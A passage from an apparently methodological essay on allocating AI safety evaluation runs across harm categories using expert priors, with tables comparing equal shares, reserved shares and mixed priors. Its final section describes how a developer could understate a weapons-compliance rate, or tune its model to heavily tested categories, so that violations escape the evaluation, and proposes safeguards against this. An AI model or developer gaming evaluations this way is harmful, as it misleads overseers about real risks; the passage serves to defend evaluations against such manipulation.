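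Ferrini and Scarpa, however, use "wrong information" to mean a wrong form of model. They built their designs on the assumption that a respondent's random errors were unrelated across options, but in the simulated data two of the three options shared an error. The bias they found is also in a ratio of two estimated coefficients, which is only approximately unbiased in samples of 100 to 500. This is probably why their finding doesn't contradict the result for simple rates.

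Milder errors do much less harm. *Semi-Bayesian D-Optimal Choice Designs for Mixtures* (Ruseckaite, 2012) tested designs built from three wrong priors: one with effects 25% too small, one with effects 25% too large, and one with positive effects doubled and negative ones halved. In one problem with strong effects, the best possible D-error was 33.2. The wrong priors gave 39.3, 35.4 and 47.6 respectively, and the zero-effect design gave 164.4. Over ten other sets of true effects, the worst of the wrong priors gave a D-error averaging 4% above the best, compared with 10% for the zero-effect design.

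These studies are reasonably consistent. Ruseckaite's designs coped with wrong priors, but those priors always had the right sign and were off by at most a factor of two. Walker and colleagues' point-guess design coped when the true value was between 0.5 and 1.5 times the guess. Informed designs do worse than uninformed ones when the prior is further off than that, or when the model behind the design is wrong. An AI evaluator who borrows an effect from a different type of task can easily make a prior error that large.

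### Clean results from too few runs

Most of these studies measure average precision. A safety evaluator worries more specifically that a wrong prior will produce a reassuring result. If a category's true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1−p)^n. If the evaluator sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/n.

The best allocation for the average rate gives weapons 283 runs. If none is a violation, the upper bound is about 1.1%, more than twice the 0.5% that the experts expected. With equal shares, weapons would get 1,000 runs and the bound would be about 0.3%. An evaluator who has to show that the rate is below 1% needs 299 clean runs, so 283 runs would be too few even if all of them were clean.

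This problem gets worse as the experts become more confident. If they had put the weapons rate at 0.01%, the same rule would have allocated 44 runs to weapons, and 44 clean runs leave an upper bound of 6.6% on the rate. A true rate of 2% would go unnoticed 41% of the time. The caution rule in optstop guards against a similar false reassurance when an evaluation stops early, but it can't add runs to the plan.

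### Reserving a share of the runs

A simple remedy is to divide a fixed share s of the budget equally among the categories and use the prior to allocate only the rest. With a budget of B runs and k categories, every category then gets at least sB/k runs even if the prior is wrong, compared with B/k under equal allocation. The variance of an estimated rate is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so no category's variance can exceed 1/s times its variance under equal allocation. If half of the runs are divided equally, the variance can at most double.

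Reserving half of the 3,000 runs gives each category 500 runs plus half of its runs in the experts' allocation, for a total of about 1,420 for insults, 938 for phishing and 642 for weapons. The table shows how the plan changes with the reserved share. The last two columns give the change in the variance of the average rate, compared with equal shares.

| Share reserved | Weapons runs | Upper bound after a clean result | If the experts are right | If their order is backwards |
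|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 1.1% | −29% | +204% |
| A quarter | 462 | 0.65% | −27% | +94% |
| Half | 642 | 0.47% | −21% | +45% |
| Three quarters | 821 | 0.36% | −13% | +18% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0% | 0% |

Reserving the first quarter reduces the saving by two percentage points and removes more than half of the loss from a backwards order. Reserving half keeps nearly three quarters of the saving. Later quarters reduce the saving by more and remove less of the loss, so reserving between a quarter and a half is sensible unless the evaluator has particular reason to distrust the prior.

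Another way to hedge is to change the prior. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) recommends simulating data that conflict with the prior and, if the conflict causes problems, mixing a less informative component into the prior. That advice concerns the analysis of the results, but a planner can do the same with a design prior. If the evaluator gives the experts' rates 80% weight and a flat distribution from 0% to 100% in every category the other 20%, the best allocation for the average rate becomes 1,481, 881 and 638 runs, almost the same as with half of the runs reserved. The reserved share is easier to explain, and its guarantee doesn't depend on any prior.

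### Testing the plan against other priors

A planner can check how much an allocation depends on the prior by recalculating it under several priors. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) does this for cancer patients whose tumours have high or low levels of the protein PD-L1. When the outcome is the time until the disease progresses, the split between the two groups is even under two normal priors, as it would be without prior information, but about 59 to 41 under two priors with a more flexible shape. Whether the prior treated the two groups' effects as related made almost no difference.

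The next table applies the same check to the three categories of harmful requests. For each prior, it also shows the percentage change in average variance, compared with equal shares, under two fixed plans. One is the experts' allocation (1,841, 876 and 283), and the other is the plan with half of the runs reserved.

| Prior for the three rates | Best allocation | Experts' allocation | Half reserved |
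|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30%, 5% and 0.5% | 1,841 / 876 / 283 | −29% | −21% |
| Same centres, standard deviations 0.5, 1 and 2 in log-odds | 1,602 / 888 / 510 | −11% | −16% |
| Same centres, standard deviations 2.33 times as large | 1,376 / 929 / 695 | +15% | −7% |
| 20% weight on a flat distribution | 1,481 / 881 / 638 | +4% | −11% |
| Weapons rate ten times as high | 1,538 / 731 / 731 | +10% | −11% |
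| Same rate in every category | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | +74% | +11% |
| Order backwards | 283 / 876 / 1,841 | +204% | +45% |

The third row applies the correction for experts whose 95% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With that correction, even the best allocation saves only 7% over equal shares, and the experts' original allocation is worse than equal shares. The plan that reserves half of the runs beats equal shares in five of the seven rows.

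These numbers suggest a rule for when to use equal shares. The evaluator widens the experts' ranges according to their track record, finds the best allocation under the widened prior, and uses equal shares if that allocation saves less than about 10%. The threshold is a judgement, but a saving of 7% is hardly worth the trouble of eliciting and defending a prior. The evaluator in the third row would therefore use equal shares.

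If the experts' rates are either right or exactly reversed, their allocation beats equal shares on average only when the chance of a reversal is below 1 in 8. Reserving half of the runs raises that threshold to about 1 in 3. Individual academics have picked the better of two policies only 65% of the time, so an evaluator may not want to assume that the chance of a reversal is below 1 in 8 and go without a reserve.

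For yes/no outcomes with as many cells as parameters, equal shares are D-optimal whatever the rates are. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (Bu, Majumdar and Yang, 2019) shows that this generally stops being true with three or more outcome categories, where equal allocation can be quite inefficient. An evaluator whose grader distinguishes refusal, partial compliance and full compliance should therefore calculate the loss in efficiency before falling back on equal shares.

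### Who supplies the prior

Separate priors keep a developer's beliefs out of the published rate, but whoever supplies the design prior can still influence what the evaluation tests. The rest of this argument is based on the arithmetic above, not on documented cases.

Suppose a developer suspects that its model complies with 2% of weapons requests but tells the evaluator that the rate is 0.01%. An evaluator planning for the average rate would give weapons the 44 runs calculated earlier and would miss the problem 41% of the time, even with a proper analysis. An honest but overconfident developer would cause the same result. With half of the runs reserved, weapons would get 522 runs, and the chance of missing the problem would fall to about 1 in 38,000.

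How much a false prior can shift the runs depends on the evaluator's goal. If the goal is to estimate each category's log-odds separately, claiming that violations are rare in a category increases its runs. To reduce the runs on weapons, the developer would have to claim that violations there are common. Even a claim of 30% would leave the category 731 runs, and few developers would want to make that claim.

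Independent elicitation further limits the damage from a wrong prior. The evaluator can ask outside experts the same questions as the developer, without showing either group the other's answers, and calculate an allocation from each. The evaluator then takes the larger allocation for each category and scales the results down to fit the budget. If the outsiders expect 0.5% for weapons and the developer says 0.01%, weapons gets 262 runs, compared with 283 from the outsiders' prior alone. The developer can still add runs to a category that the outsiders overlooked. If both groups overlook the same category, only the reserved share helps.

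Before the first run, the evaluator can pre-register the design prior and who supplied it, the number of runs per category, the weights for the average, how the items will be drawn, any rule for changing the plan, and the formula for the reported rates. Anyone can then recompute the allocation from the prior and check whether the evaluator followed it. Over time, these records also form a history of each supplier's forecasts, which later evaluators can use to correct new ones.

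A published prior could show outsiders where a developer expects its model to fail and let the developer prepare the model for the categories that will get the most runs. The evaluator can avoid both problems by depositing the record with a third party and publishing it only with the results. Very sensitive categories may need to stay out of the published version, but the third party can still confirm that the evaluator kept to the plan.
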